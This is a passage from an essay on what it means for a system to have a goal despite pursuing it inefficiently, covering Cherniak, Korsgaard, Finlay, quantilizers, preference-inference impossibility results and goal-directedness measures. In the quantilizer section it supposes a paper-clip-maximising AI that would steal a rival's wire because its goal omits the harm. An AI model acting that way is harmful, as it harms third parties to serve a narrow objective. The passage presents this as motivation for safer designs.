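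Cherniak argued for this by ruling out the alternatives on either side. One is to require no rationality at all, for example by saying that people believe whatever they would agree to if asked. He objected that we could then predict almost nothing from what someone believes and wants. In one story, Sherlock Holmes wants to know where his opponent has hidden a photograph. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to rescue the photograph. If believing there was a fire and wanting to keep the photograph made no action more likely than any other, Holmes would have had no reason to expect this.

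The other alternative is to require an agent to take every apparently appropriate action. Cherniak gave three reasons for rejecting this:

- We don't actually apply this standard. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms they accept. Their failure to work it out doesn't show that they don't accept the axioms.
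- No human being could meet it, so adopting it would mean giving up nearly all our predictions of what people will do. Cherniak called this "a sulk because of human finitude".
- Trying to meet it would be irrational. Time spent making sure that every action is appropriate is time taken from more urgent things, such as getting out of the way of a flood.

If having beliefs and desires requires some rationality but not perfect rationality, we still need to know how much. Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of any standard below perfection. Cherniak answered that the standard depends on the creature's psychology. People find some inferences much easier than others, and failing to make an easy one counts more heavily against their meeting the standard.

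What people have in mind at the time also matters. Suppose a tenant believes that playing the trumpet will anger his landlord. It would be very strange if he thought of this while playing and didn't conclude that the landlord will be angry, but his failure is much easier to understand if the landlord hasn't crossed his mind all day. Similarly, a woman who forgets her swimming class hasn't put together what she knows. It would be much more puzzling if she was thinking that the class was about to start and that she wanted to go, but couldn't see that this gave her any reason to leave the house.

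Cherniak accepted that the condition is vague. We can warn someone not to sit on a fragile antique chair even if we don't know exactly how much weight it would bear.

He also distinguished the rationality that someone needs to have beliefs from the rationality she ought to have. Roughly, she ought to make every inference she can that seems useful to her, but she needs to make only some of them to have beliefs. Carelessness can therefore be a fault without being evidence that she has no beliefs or desires. The same distinction lets us criticise someone for pursuing a goal inefficiently without denying that she has it.

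### What this means for the robot and its camera

Suppose we say that Alexander's robot wants to see no blue, and believes that shooting a blue thing stops the thing from looking blue. Every shot is then apparently appropriate. Shooting the camera is also appropriate, but only if the robot believes that doing so would stop it from seeing blue. Even then, the robot has left out one appropriate action while taking many others, which Cherniak's condition allows.

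So the intact camera does not show that the robot lacks the goal. But Cherniak added a second requirement, negative rationality: an agent must not attempt too many inappropriate actions. Without it, almost any system could qualify as having the goal. A turret firing at random in a room with 10 blue objects and 90 others would hit something blue about once in ten shots, so it would take some of the actions appropriate to a desire to destroy blue things. It would also take some of the actions appropriate to a desire to destroy green things, or anything else in the room.

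A robot with a poor camera might aim at blue objects in only 30% of its shots. That is three times the rate expected by chance, so it gives us some reason to expect the next shot to be at something blue. The requirement of negative rationality is too vague to settle whether 30% is enough. At 10%, the rate expected by chance, ascribing the goal would not help us predict the robot's targets.

Alexander's robot has excellent aim, but it constantly searches for blue, which works against the goal of seeing no blue. By the requirement of negative rationality, this searching counts far more against the robot having that goal than its leaving the camera intact does. Having less blue in the world remains the better candidate for its goal.

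Passing Cherniak's test once doesn't prove that the robot has the goal of reducing blue. Cherniak offered his condition as necessary, not sufficient, and it also concerns what an agent would do in other circumstances. If the robot wants less blue and comes to believe that its laser makes blue things grow, it should at least sometimes stop firing. Alexander's basic robot would keep firing, because no step in its program depends on a belief about the laser. Wei Dai's version would stop if someone changed its predictions in this way, because it chooses each shot for its expected result. The two robots fire exactly the same shots in ordinary surroundings, so the difference between them is not one of efficiency.

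### Can someone have an end and not take the means?

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard asked why we ought to take the means to our ends. Most philosophers thought it obvious that we should. Korsgaard argued that this can be a genuine requirement only if we can fail to meet it.

*Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the problem with the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who commands only what is going to happen anyway. For example, he waits until evening to order the sun to set. If people inevitably took the means to their ends, it would be just as pointless to tell them that they ought to.

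Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, distinguishes this kind of failure from an ordinary mistake. Someone who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, thinking it is vodka, is mistaken about what is in the glass, but her action makes sense given what she believes. If we explained every failure to take the means by saying that the person either had made a mistake or didn't really want the end, nobody could ever be irrational by her own standards. "You ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would then be only a prediction of what you would do if you knew the facts, like "he ought to be home by now" said of someone who left work an hour ago.

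Korsgaard concluded that people can have a goal, know how to achieve it and still not act, for example because of addiction or rage. An addict may tell himself that the drug will do him no harm just this once. She thought he typically makes this excuse after he has already failed to control himself.

Korsgaard also thought that having an end involves taking the means. Following Kant, she distinguished willing something from merely wishing for it. To will an end is to set oneself to bring it about, and so to use the means. The difficulty is that someone who doesn't take the means then doesn't seem to will the end, and if she doesn't will it, she isn't violating any requirement.

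Stephen Finlay pressed this objection in *Against All Reason?*, which he first wrote between 2000 and 2003. He argued that intending an end simply is intending to do whatever you believe is necessary for it. Suppose I intend to spot the kitten on a dark floor before I step on it, and believe that I can do so only by turning on the light. On his view, I then intend to turn on the light, and I can stop intending to only by giving up on spotting the kitten or forgetting that I need the light.

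Finlay applied this to one of Korsgaard's own examples, a woman who is determined to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror when her turn comes. Korsgaard thought the woman still willed the end, but Finlay thought that, as she turned away, she was no longer resolved to ride. He said much the same about a smoker who has resolved never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. The smoker may still wish he could stop, and may promise himself that this cigarette will be the last, but Finlay could not imagine him still intending never to smoke again.

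Korsgaard could reply with an argument from her 1996 work, which Finlay quotes. She argued that willing an end means committing oneself to it for other occasions too, including those when one will be tempted to give up. Someone may be derailed by "difficulty or dread or dullness" now and then, but someone who always lets this happen never really wills an end.

Finlay questioned why a past resolution should bind anyone. A child who resolves never to make her own children eat vegetables is not irrational when, as a mother, she makes them do it, even if she never consciously withdrew the resolution. This is a fair objection to treating every old resolution as binding, but it doesn't show that people lose their goals whenever they give in to temptation. Suppose the smoker throws away his cigarettes every morning, chews gum all day, and smokes one on most evenings. He may not intend to abstain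 when he strikes the match, but over the month his behaviour is plainly directed toward giving up. It would be odd to say that he had thirty separate goals that each lasted until the evening.

Korsgaard's reply therefore suits lasting goals better, while Finlay may be right about what someone intends at a given moment. If the smoker never threw anything away, never tried to resist and never looked for help, although he knew how and was able to, we would say that he only wished he could stop. (The condition about being able to matters. A prisoner who means to visit his sister when he is released still has that goal, even if there is nothing he can do about it yet.)

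Finlay's strict view also allows a lot of inefficiency. He thought it unreasonable to require people always to act in the most efficient way, and held that someone who intends an end needs to intend only one sufficient means to it. A robot that wanted to see no blue could shoot its camera, turn to the wall or shoot every blue object, and on this view the last would be enough. Finlay admitted in a footnote that it might be irrational to choose a worse means over a better one without good reason. But that would be a criticism of how someone pursues an end, which assumes that she has one.

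### Does a more efficient system have more of a goal?

If having a goal is a matter of degree, inefficiency might weaken the goal without removing it. In their 2021 review, Shimi, Campolo and Collman found that writers on goal-directedness mostly require only a minimal amount of ideal accomplishment. In accounts based on behaviour, such as Dennett's, a system must do well enough for its goal to be recognisable. Beyond that point, good and bad chess players are both trying to win but differ in what they believe about the game. Accounts based on internal structure don't require even this minimal success, because a system can have the right structure without its behaviour ever revealing its goal.

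The review cites some experimental support. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote a program that infers from an agent's actions which of a few possible goals it has. The program assumes that the agent has limited ability to plan, and it can sometimes identify the goal even when the agent plans badly.

The reviewers found that in behavioural accounts, goal-directedness increases with efficiency, because these accounts explain a system's behaviour by assuming that it moves toward its goal as efficiently as its beliefs allow. Accounts based on internal structure suggest a similar link, since they often rely on the system searching for the best option. The reviewers therefore proposed testing any definition of goal-directedness by whether efficiency increases with it. They were collecting other people's intuitions and didn't necessarily share them.

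These intuitions may partly reflect how easily we can recognise a goal. If a woman walks straight toward the railway station, we can guess where she is going after two streets, but if a man wanders all over town first, we may not know until he buys a ticket. Her efficiency gives us better evidence of her goal sooner, but it doesn't follow that she wanted to catch a train more than he did.

### A system that is built to fall short

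The review also describes a challenge to the link between goal-directedness and efficiency. In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a kind of system designed not to pursue its goal as fully as it can. She worried that the utility function people give a machine may leave out something they care about, so a machine that takes the highest-scoring action by that function might do something terrible.

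A quantilizer starts with a base probability for each possible action, such as the chance that an ordinary person would choose it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps actions from the top down until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, q. If the last action would take the total past q, it keeps only enough of that action's probability to reach q. It then picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has kept.

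Suppose a system runs a paper-clip factory, and its utility function counts only the clips made each day. The base probabilities describe what human managers do.

| Action | Clips per day | Base probability | Quantilizer, q = 40% | Quantilizer, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a rival's wire | 2,000 | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Run two shifts | 1,500 | 9% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Run one shift on a serviced machine | 1,000 | 30% | 75% | 0% |
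| Run one shift on a worn machine | 600 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Leave the machine off | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average clips per day** | | **695** | **1,138** | **1,550** |

When q is 10%, the system keeps only the first two actions, whose base probabilities add up to 10%. It divides each probability by 0.1, so it steals one time in ten. A system that maximised the number of clips would steal every time, because its goal leaves out the harm of stealing. No action's probability can exceed 1/q times its base probability, so a larger q gives more protection against such omissions but produces fewer clips.

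The reviewers suggested that a quantilizer is meant to be less efficient while still fully accomplishing its goal. In the example, suppose a customer orders 900 clips, due by the end of the day. Both quantilizers would always fill the order, though they would usually take longer than the thief. The human managers would fill it only 40% of the time.

A quantilizer is a difficult case for the principle suggested earlier to replace Alexander's premise. Under that principle, a system with a goal takes a much better means when it knows of one, can use it and has no reason not to. The quantilizer has ranked the actions, so it has identified the one that makes the most paper clips, but it usually takes a different one. Its designers have a good reason for this, but nothing in the system represents that reason. So either the quantilizer doesn't have the goal of making paper clips, or the principle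 is too strong.

The principle seems too strong, because the number of clips still has a large effect on what the quantilizer does. Suppose someone improves the machine so that one shift on it, when serviced, makes 3,000 clips. That action would move to the top of the list, and since its base probability is 30%, it would fill the whole top 10%. The quantilizer with q at 10%, which had never chosen this action before, would now choose it every time.

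As q rises, this effect gets weaker. At 80%, the system only rules out leaving the machine off. At 100%, it rules out nothing and copies the human managers, however many clips that produces. Its choices would then give us no reason to say it was trying to make paper clips. The goal has less and less influence on what the system does, but there is no obvious value below 100% at which it disappears.

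In this example, efficiency and goal-directedness increase together, but only if we judge efficiency by what the system could have done. A maximising system that has only the worn machine would make 600 clips a day, about half as many as the quantilizer with q at 40%, even though it always chooses the action that makes the most clips. Its output is low because of its equipment, so the low output is no reason to think the system is less directed toward making paper clips.

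## If poor pursuit is allowed, what stops any behaviour from serving any goal?

A quantilizer can have the goal of making paper clips even though it usually doesn't choose the action that makes the most. But if we allow this, we may seem free to ascribe any goal to anything. We could count every apparent mistake as part of the goal, so that the system never fails. Or we could keep the goal we first ascribed and blame every failure on incompetence.

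### Counting every mistake as part of the goal

One commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* was willing to count a bug that made the robot miss some blue objects as part of the robot's goal. Another asked the first whether he reasoned the same way about people, and he replied that deeds reveal intentions better than words do. The questioner answered sarcastically that persuading people to sign up for cryonics (freezing bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later) must have been a waste of time, since anyone who wanted to live would have signed up already. People are biased, and it doesn't help them to hear that whatever they already do is what they really want.

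Some writers have argued that a highly capable agent must act as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it. The man whose preferences among three flats went round in a circle, for example, would pay a small fee for each of three swaps and end up back in his original flat with less money. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that maximising expected utility doesn't imply having goals in the ordinary sense, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

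Grace (2021), in an essay for the research group AI Impacts, illustrates the argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. If we give the value 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does, and 0 to every other history, the creature gets the highest possible utility. So does the man with the flats, if he likes moving house. In Grace's example, an airline boasts that it has exploited a passenger in this way, but she isn't worried, presumably because she wanted the trip.

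In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo broadly agreed with Shah but found the issue more complicated. He argued that we can learn something about real behaviour from such theorems only if we restrict what an agent's preferences can be about. Without a restriction, we can write down an agent's utility function only after observing its behaviour, so we can't use the function to predict what the agent will do next.

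### Blaming every mistake on incompetence

Cherniak's minimal condition does not by itself rule out the claim that a stone on a hillside is seeking the sea and failing. The stone does nothing that would bring it closer to the sea, but the condition compares an agent's actions with its beliefs. If we say the stone believes that lying still is the quickest way to the sea, then lying still is the appropriate action. Unless we limit the false beliefs and other faults that we may ascribe to a system, nothing it does can count against its having any goal we choose.

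Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this problem precise. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. They divided an agent into a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its faults. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

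$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer can see what the agent does, which reveals its policy π, but has to work out both its reward function R and the planner p that turns R into π. This is like having to name two numbers when told only that they add up to 10. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, even if only one that produces the same policy whatever the reward.

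Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme solutions, which the table applies to the blue-minimising robot.

| Description of the robot | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 for firing when it sees blue and for rolling on when it doesn't, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perverse | −1 for firing when it sees blue and for rolling on when it doesn't, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
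| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows the robot's program whatever the reward |

All three robots fire the same shots. The same trick works with a more natural goal. Suppose the robot wants less blue in the world and plans fairly well, but doesn't understand holograms or lenses. We could equally say that it wants *more* blue and that its planner does, for any goal, what the first planner would do for the opposite goal. The two reversals cancel out, so the robot behaves the same under both descriptions.

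More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. But the choice of goal matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the robot. Clearing away blue objects would please a robot that wanted less blue and frustrate one that wanted more. Armstrong and Mindermann measure such mistakes by regret, which is how far the result falls short of the best the helper could have achieved. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function that fits everything observed makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

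### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

The natural response is to prefer the simplest combination of goal and planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the combination.

Suppose, to invent some figures, that the shortest program for the robot's behaviour has 40 lines. Any combination of planner and goal that fits the behaviour needs roughly 40 lines or more, because running the planner on the goal is itself a program for the behaviour. The indifferent description adds only two lines to this minimum, one that sets all rewards to 0 and one that makes the planner ignore them. The competent description takes a few lines more. The perverse description adds only a couple of minus signs to the competent one.

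On the sensible description, the robot wants less blue and has certain blind spots. The goal may take only 5 lines, but the planner needs at least about 35, and probably more, because it has to make exactly the robot's mistakes about holograms, lenses and mirrors. Simplicity therefore gives us no reason to choose this description over the indifferent one. It also doesn't count against the reversed version, in which the robot wants more blue, since that is only a couple of minus signs longer.

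Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the extreme descriptions are close to the simplest, given a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They could only argue informally that a sensible description of a person is more complex, mainly because it has to specify how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment, an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. A sensible description has to specify how much of each offer was a mistake, which we can't work out from the offers alone. People also disagree about such things. For example, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

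Other measures of simplicity don't seem to work better. Counting the program's running time as well as its length still favours the indifferent description. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the three extremes, but it would still let us use the indifferent description in some situations and the competent one in the rest.

People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred from this that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that they don't get these from observation alone. They didn't conclude that we can never know what anyone wants.

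### Is the goal simpler than the behaviour?

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepted that Shah's argument was sound but thought it missed that treating an object as a maximiser is only sometimes a good way to explain it. Every object perfectly maximises a utility function fitted to its actual effects, but a function fitted to a twitching creature is as complicated as the twitching, so it explains nothing.

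To apply this constraint, we have to compare explanations that use a goal and a reasonably competent planner with explanations that mention no goal. We can't just choose the simplest goal, because no goal is simpler than wanting nothing.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device if we describe it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. They discuss three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that plays well even without searching ahead. Describing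 the network's responses would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

They tested the idea on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle chose its next move from its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. There are about 280 trillion fixed rules of this kind, and the calculation also allowed for random departures from them. As an agent, it headed for one of the balloons but sometimes took a wrong step. Orseau and colleagues didn't assume any particular error rate and averaged over all of them. They gave the two kinds of description equal chances at the start. If A is the probability of the observed path under the agent descriptions and D its probability under the device descriptions, the probability that the triangle is an agent is

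$$\frac{A}{A + D}$$

The table gives the odds that follow from their figures.

| Path | Favoured description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

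The third path was barely half as efficient as it could have been, yet it pointed to an agent more strongly than the direct path did. This is partly because a longer path provides more evidence. The balloon was also hard to reach, so a device was unlikely to get there by reacting to whatever was in front of it.

Which description does better depends heavily on what we assume an agent can do. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to a different one. The calculation overwhelmingly favoured the agent description when it allowed agents to change their goals, and the device description when it didn't.

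Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem of the perverse planner by giving their agents only four possible goals and making their errors random. An agent with an error rate of 100% never takes the best step toward its balloon, but it chooses at random among the other steps, so describing a system this way usually predicts its path poorly. The researchers don't claim that the resulting probability is objective, because it depends on which goals and rules the observer considers and how likely each seems at the start.

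### Does the goal predict what happens next?

If a stone were seeking the sea, we would expect its behaviour to depend in some way on where the sea is. But if the coast were to the north instead of the south, the stone would lie where it does now. A bad sailor who never reaches port is different because she tends to turn the boat when she learns that the port is in another direction.

Changing the circumstances can therefore show that a goal we have fitted to past behaviour is wrong. This test is less effective when the goal already covers every circumstance. The competent description of the robot gives a reward for each action in each situation, so it fits what the robot does with the lens and the hologram. The perverse description fits too. To rule out a goal by changing the circumstances, we need to assume something about the planner.

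An example from Armstrong and Mindermann shows how the assumption works. Alice is playing poker against Bob and can call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold and let him win. Only one pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a lot of money, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand.

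We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob has the weaker hand. If she wants the money, she should call, and if she wants him to win, she should fold. But this test works only if we assume she does what serves her aim. If she reliably did the opposite, calling would show that she wanted Bob to win. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we make many such assumptions whenever we interpret other people's behaviour.

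### Can we find the goal by looking inside?

If Alice were a computer program, we might be able to tell what she wants by reading her code, without watching another hand of poker. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two versions of such a program. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50%. Anyone reading the programs would say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

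This only works if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might record something else, and nothing in a human brain has a label. We also need a view about which internal structures amount to a goal, and people already disagreed about whether feedback is enough or a representation is required.

### Which mistakes should we expect?

We can also decide in advance which mistakes are likely. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assumed that agents go wrong mainly because planning is hard. The agent in their model searches for a plan until it reaches a limit, then follows the most promising partial plan it has found. It plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The search is partly random. In a comment on *Focus*, an essay about systems that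 are bad at achieving their goals, one of the researchers explained that this model separates competence, or how well an agent searches, from effort, or how long it searches.

Their program watches an agent and keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. It extends the plans as the agent moves, and gives more weight to guesses that match what the agent does. In one test, the agent moves through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. On one path, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem, but the program still correctly infers that the blue gem was its goal.

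The researchers compared the program with an older method that assumes agents know the best policy but sometimes choose the wrong action at random. On another path, the agent picked up a key, then turned back to fetch a second one that it needed for the blue gem. The older method still rated the yellow gem as the more likely goal, because it treated turning back as a random error, while the new program switched to blue. In a small pilot study, eight people guessed the agent's goal at regular points along ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with the new program's and 0.51 with the older method's.

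The next table shows how often each method ranked the right goal first when given three-quarters of a path, in tests that included both efficient and inefficient agents. The older method often couldn't finish its calculations, so the researchers also ran a version that was given the situations that would come up, which no real observer could know in advance.

| Task | Possible goals | Guessing at random | New program | Older method | Older method with advance knowledge |
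|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger to the right place | 3 | 33% | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Collecting a gem | 3 | 33% | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | 20% | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 5% | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The inefficient agents in these tests planned just as the program assumed, which made their goals easier to identify. But the program also did fairly well on paths from five people, identifying 79% of their goals in the gem task and 73% in the block task. Its accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when block-stacking agents used a cruder rule of thumb than the program assumed.

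These results show that failure doesn't have to hide a goal. They don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the program considers only a short list of goals and one kind of planner. Suppose an agent that wants the blue gem has a 20% chance of turning back at a certain point, and one that wants the yellow gem has a 2% chance. If both goals were equally likely at first, then once the agent turns back, the probability that it wants the blue gem is

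$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.02} \approx 0.91$$

A third possibility is a perverse agent that wants to avoid the blue gem but always acts as if it wanted it, so it too has a 20% chance of turning back. If all three are equally likely at first, the probability that the agent wants the blue gem is 0.20 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.48, and the perverse agent is just as probable. Nothing the agent does later can distinguish the two. This tie doesn't arise for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues because they leave perverse planners off the list.

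### What would settle the robot's case?

In ordinary surroundings, it is hard to tell whether the robot is better described by its program or by the goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world. Suppose the program predicts 99% of what the robot does, and the goal, with an allowance for random errors, predicts 90%. After 20 ordinary choices that both predict correctly, the odds favour the program by only about 7 to 1, which is (0.99/0.90)<sup>20</sup>. If we then fit the colour-inverting lens and the robot fires at ten yellow objects, each shot counts as an error under the goal description, with a probability of 10%. The odds in favour of the program rise to about 60 billion to 1.

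But if we allow for a systematic error by giving the robot the fixed false belief that Wei Dai's version has, we can predict its shots at yellow objects from the goal just as well as from the program. We can therefore use each constraint to rule a goal in or out only if we make a further assumption.

| Constraint | Verdict on Alexander's robot | What the verdict assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The goal must explain the behaviour more simply than a mechanical rule does | No goal, since its program is already short | The observer has a suitable list of goals, planners and rules to compare |
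| The goal must predict behaviour in new circumstances | It doesn't have the goal of less blue | The robot would notice that its shots were useless or hitting the wrong things |
| The system's internal structure must contain the goal | No goal, since nothing in the program predicts or compares results | A goal has to be inside the system, which Kennaway would deny |
| The system's mistakes must be of an expected kind | No goal of less blue if we expect only limited planning, but possibly that goal if we also expect fixed false beliefs | We know which mistakes are likely |

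Looking at the programs seems to me the best way to settle it, because Alexander's robot and Wei Dai's differ only in how they choose their shots. But someone who thinks control is enough will care only whether the shots usually reduce the number of blue objects.

None of the constraints requires efficiency. The triangle that took 66 steps instead of 36 passes Orseau and colleagues' test easily, and the agent that wasted its key passes Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test without reaching the gem. We can exclude the stone because no plausible mistake connects lying on a hillside with wanting to reach the sea. We can exclude the perverse robot only because we assume that a system's abilities tend to serve its goal. We assumed the same about the woman at the bus stop, and it is a much weaker assumption than Alexander's premise about efficient means.

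## Can trying be measured apart from succeeding?

The Go-playing program AlphaGo consistently loses to another program, AlphaZero, but it would be odd to say that it stops aiming to win whenever its opponent is better. Adam Shimi used this example in *Focus* (2020). He accepted Dennett's view that a system has a goal if treating it as having one helps us predict what it does, but objected to the assumption that we must then predict success. We can still predict many of AlphaGo's moves against AlphaZero by supposing that it is trying to win, even though we also predict that it will lose.

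Shimi accepted that having a goal might require a minimum of competence, since someone could play a game so badly that we would doubt they were trying. He wanted to measure the trying itself, which he called focus.

### Comparing a system with learners

To find a system's focus on a goal, one would:

1. Describe the goal as a set of states, such as all the finished games that the player has won.
2. Define a reward of 1 in those states and 0 in all others.
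3. Collect every policy that reinforcement learning can produce from this reward, including the policies of half-trained learners.
4. Measure the distance between the system's policy and this collection, for example by counting the situations in which the system acts differently from the learner most like it.
5. Give the system a higher focus the smaller this distance is.

Suppose a board game has 1,000 possible positions. A weak player chooses a different move from a fully trained program in 400 of them, but differs from a half-trained program in only 20. Her distance is then at most 20, so her focus is high, even though the fully trained program would nearly always beat her.

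The definition of focus has to set a minimum amount of training for learners, which is hard to choose. A learner can start from any policy, so if we include learners with no training, every policy is in the collection and every system has the highest possible focus. Shimi suggested requiring enough training to update the learner's estimate for every state at least once. A commenter replied that a Go program that had visited every position would already be extremely capable, which would make focus a test of competence again. Shimi admitted that his condition no longer convinced him and that he had no decent alternative.

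Another commenter asked which training methods count. If all of them do, someone could invent a method that produces one particular policy whenever the goal is to win at Go, and learns normally otherwise. Any policy could then get a high focus. Shimi agreed that excluding such policies was the main problem, and wondered whether reinforcement learning was the right basis for the measure.

Another problem is that a system has the highest possible focus on a trivial goal that includes every possible state, because it achieves that goal whatever it does. Shimi proposed giving less weight to focus on trivial goals, and suggested in the comments a weight inversely proportional to the number of states in the goal. One commenter didn't want a system that fetches him bananas to count as fully focused on the goal "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". He suggested testing the system in many environments,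 which might include one with no bananas and a chessboard on which it could win in one move, and using its worst result.

Shimi liked the idea but thought that a system would always be at least as focused on a broad goal as on a narrower goal included in it. That isn't obvious. If the broad goal is to fetch bananas or deliver checkmate, and the bananas are a mile away but checkmate is one move away, a program trained on that goal will probably learn to play the move. A system that fetches the bananas will behave quite differently from that program, so it could count as less focused on the broad goal than on the narrower goal of fetching bananas.

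In another example, an agent in a row of 1,000 rooms can always either go on to the next room or return to the first. One agent learns to reach room 500 and another learns to reach room 501. Their policies need to differ only in room 500, where the first agent turns back and the second goes on. Each is therefore almost perfectly focused on the other's goal, even though the first agent never reaches room 501. Watching what the agents do in room 500 would distinguish their goals, although Shimi thought that perhaps behaviour could not. Focus obscures the difference because it gives that room no more weight than any of the other 999.

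### How much does a goal help us predict?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that needs no collection of learners, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is a measure of randomness. MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

To calculate it, they first choose a utility function, such as 1 for getting some cheese and −1 for not getting it. For every average utility that a system could achieve, they then find the most random policy that achieves it. This gives them a range of imaginary agents, from very good to very bad at getting cheese, and they use whichever best predicts the real system. The score is

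$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log_2 m(D \mid o) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's policy, U is the utility function and m is the policy of an imaginary agent. D is each decision the system makes, o is what it observes at the time, and n is the number of options it has. 𝔼 is the average over what the system actually does. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, but logarithms to base 2 give the score in bits.

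Their example is a mouse that observes whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right and then moves one way. Suppose it moves toward the cheese 90% of the time. The imaginary agent that predicts it best also does so 90% of the time. Each good choice then adds log<sub>2</sub>(0.9/0.5), or 0.848 bits, and each bad one adds log<sub>2</sub>(0.1/0.5), or −2.322 bits. The mouse's score is

$$0.9 \times 0.848 - 0.1 \times 2.322 \approx 0.53$$

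The table gives the scores of seven mice. The unreliable nose in the third row points to the correct side 60% of the time.

| What the mouse does | How often it gets the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves toward the cheese | 100% | 1 |
| Moves toward the cheese 90% of the time | 90% | 0.53 |
| Always follows an unreliable nose | 60% | 1 |
| Knows where the cheese is but moves toward it 60% of the time | 60% | 0.03 |
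| Moves at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always moves right | 50% | 0 |
| Always moves away from the cheese | 0% | 1 |

The mouse with the unreliable nose gets no more cheese than the one that knows where the cheese is but moves erratically, yet it scores far higher. It always makes the better choice given what it can smell, and MEG compares it with imaginary agents that smell the same things. Poor information therefore doesn't necessarily lower the score, as erratic choice does. But whoever calculates the score has to know what the mouse can smell. Someone who thought the mouse knew the cheese's position would give it a score of 0.03.

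In the last row, a mouse that reliably makes the worse choice gets the same score as one that reliably makes the better choice, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out this oddity themselves and suggest that anyone who dislikes it could make the score negative when a system does worse than random. This mouse would then get −1.

Without the minus sign, a system's score for a goal always equals its score for the opposite goal. MEG then can't distinguish a mouse that wants to avoid cheese from one that wants cheese but has Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner. Using the minus sign to tell them apart requires assuming that a mouse's abilities tend to serve its goal.

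False beliefs can also lower the score of a system that is trying as hard as it can. Suppose that in half of all mazes, a draught carries the smell of the cheese to the wrong side. The mouse feels the draught but doesn't know that draughts carry smells, so it always goes towards the smell. It gets the cheese half the time, no more often than a mouse that moves at random. MEG calculates which choice is better from the facts about the maze, so this mouse scores 0.

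### Evidence of trying

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is directed toward a goal and not random. A larger problem can provide more evidence, so a mouse that makes ten two-way choices can score up to 10 bits. Doubling every utility, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change the score. A system that can't affect its utility scores 0.

The measure was tested on a simulated agent that has to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. As the agent was made to choose at random more often, its score fell toward 0, as one would expect.

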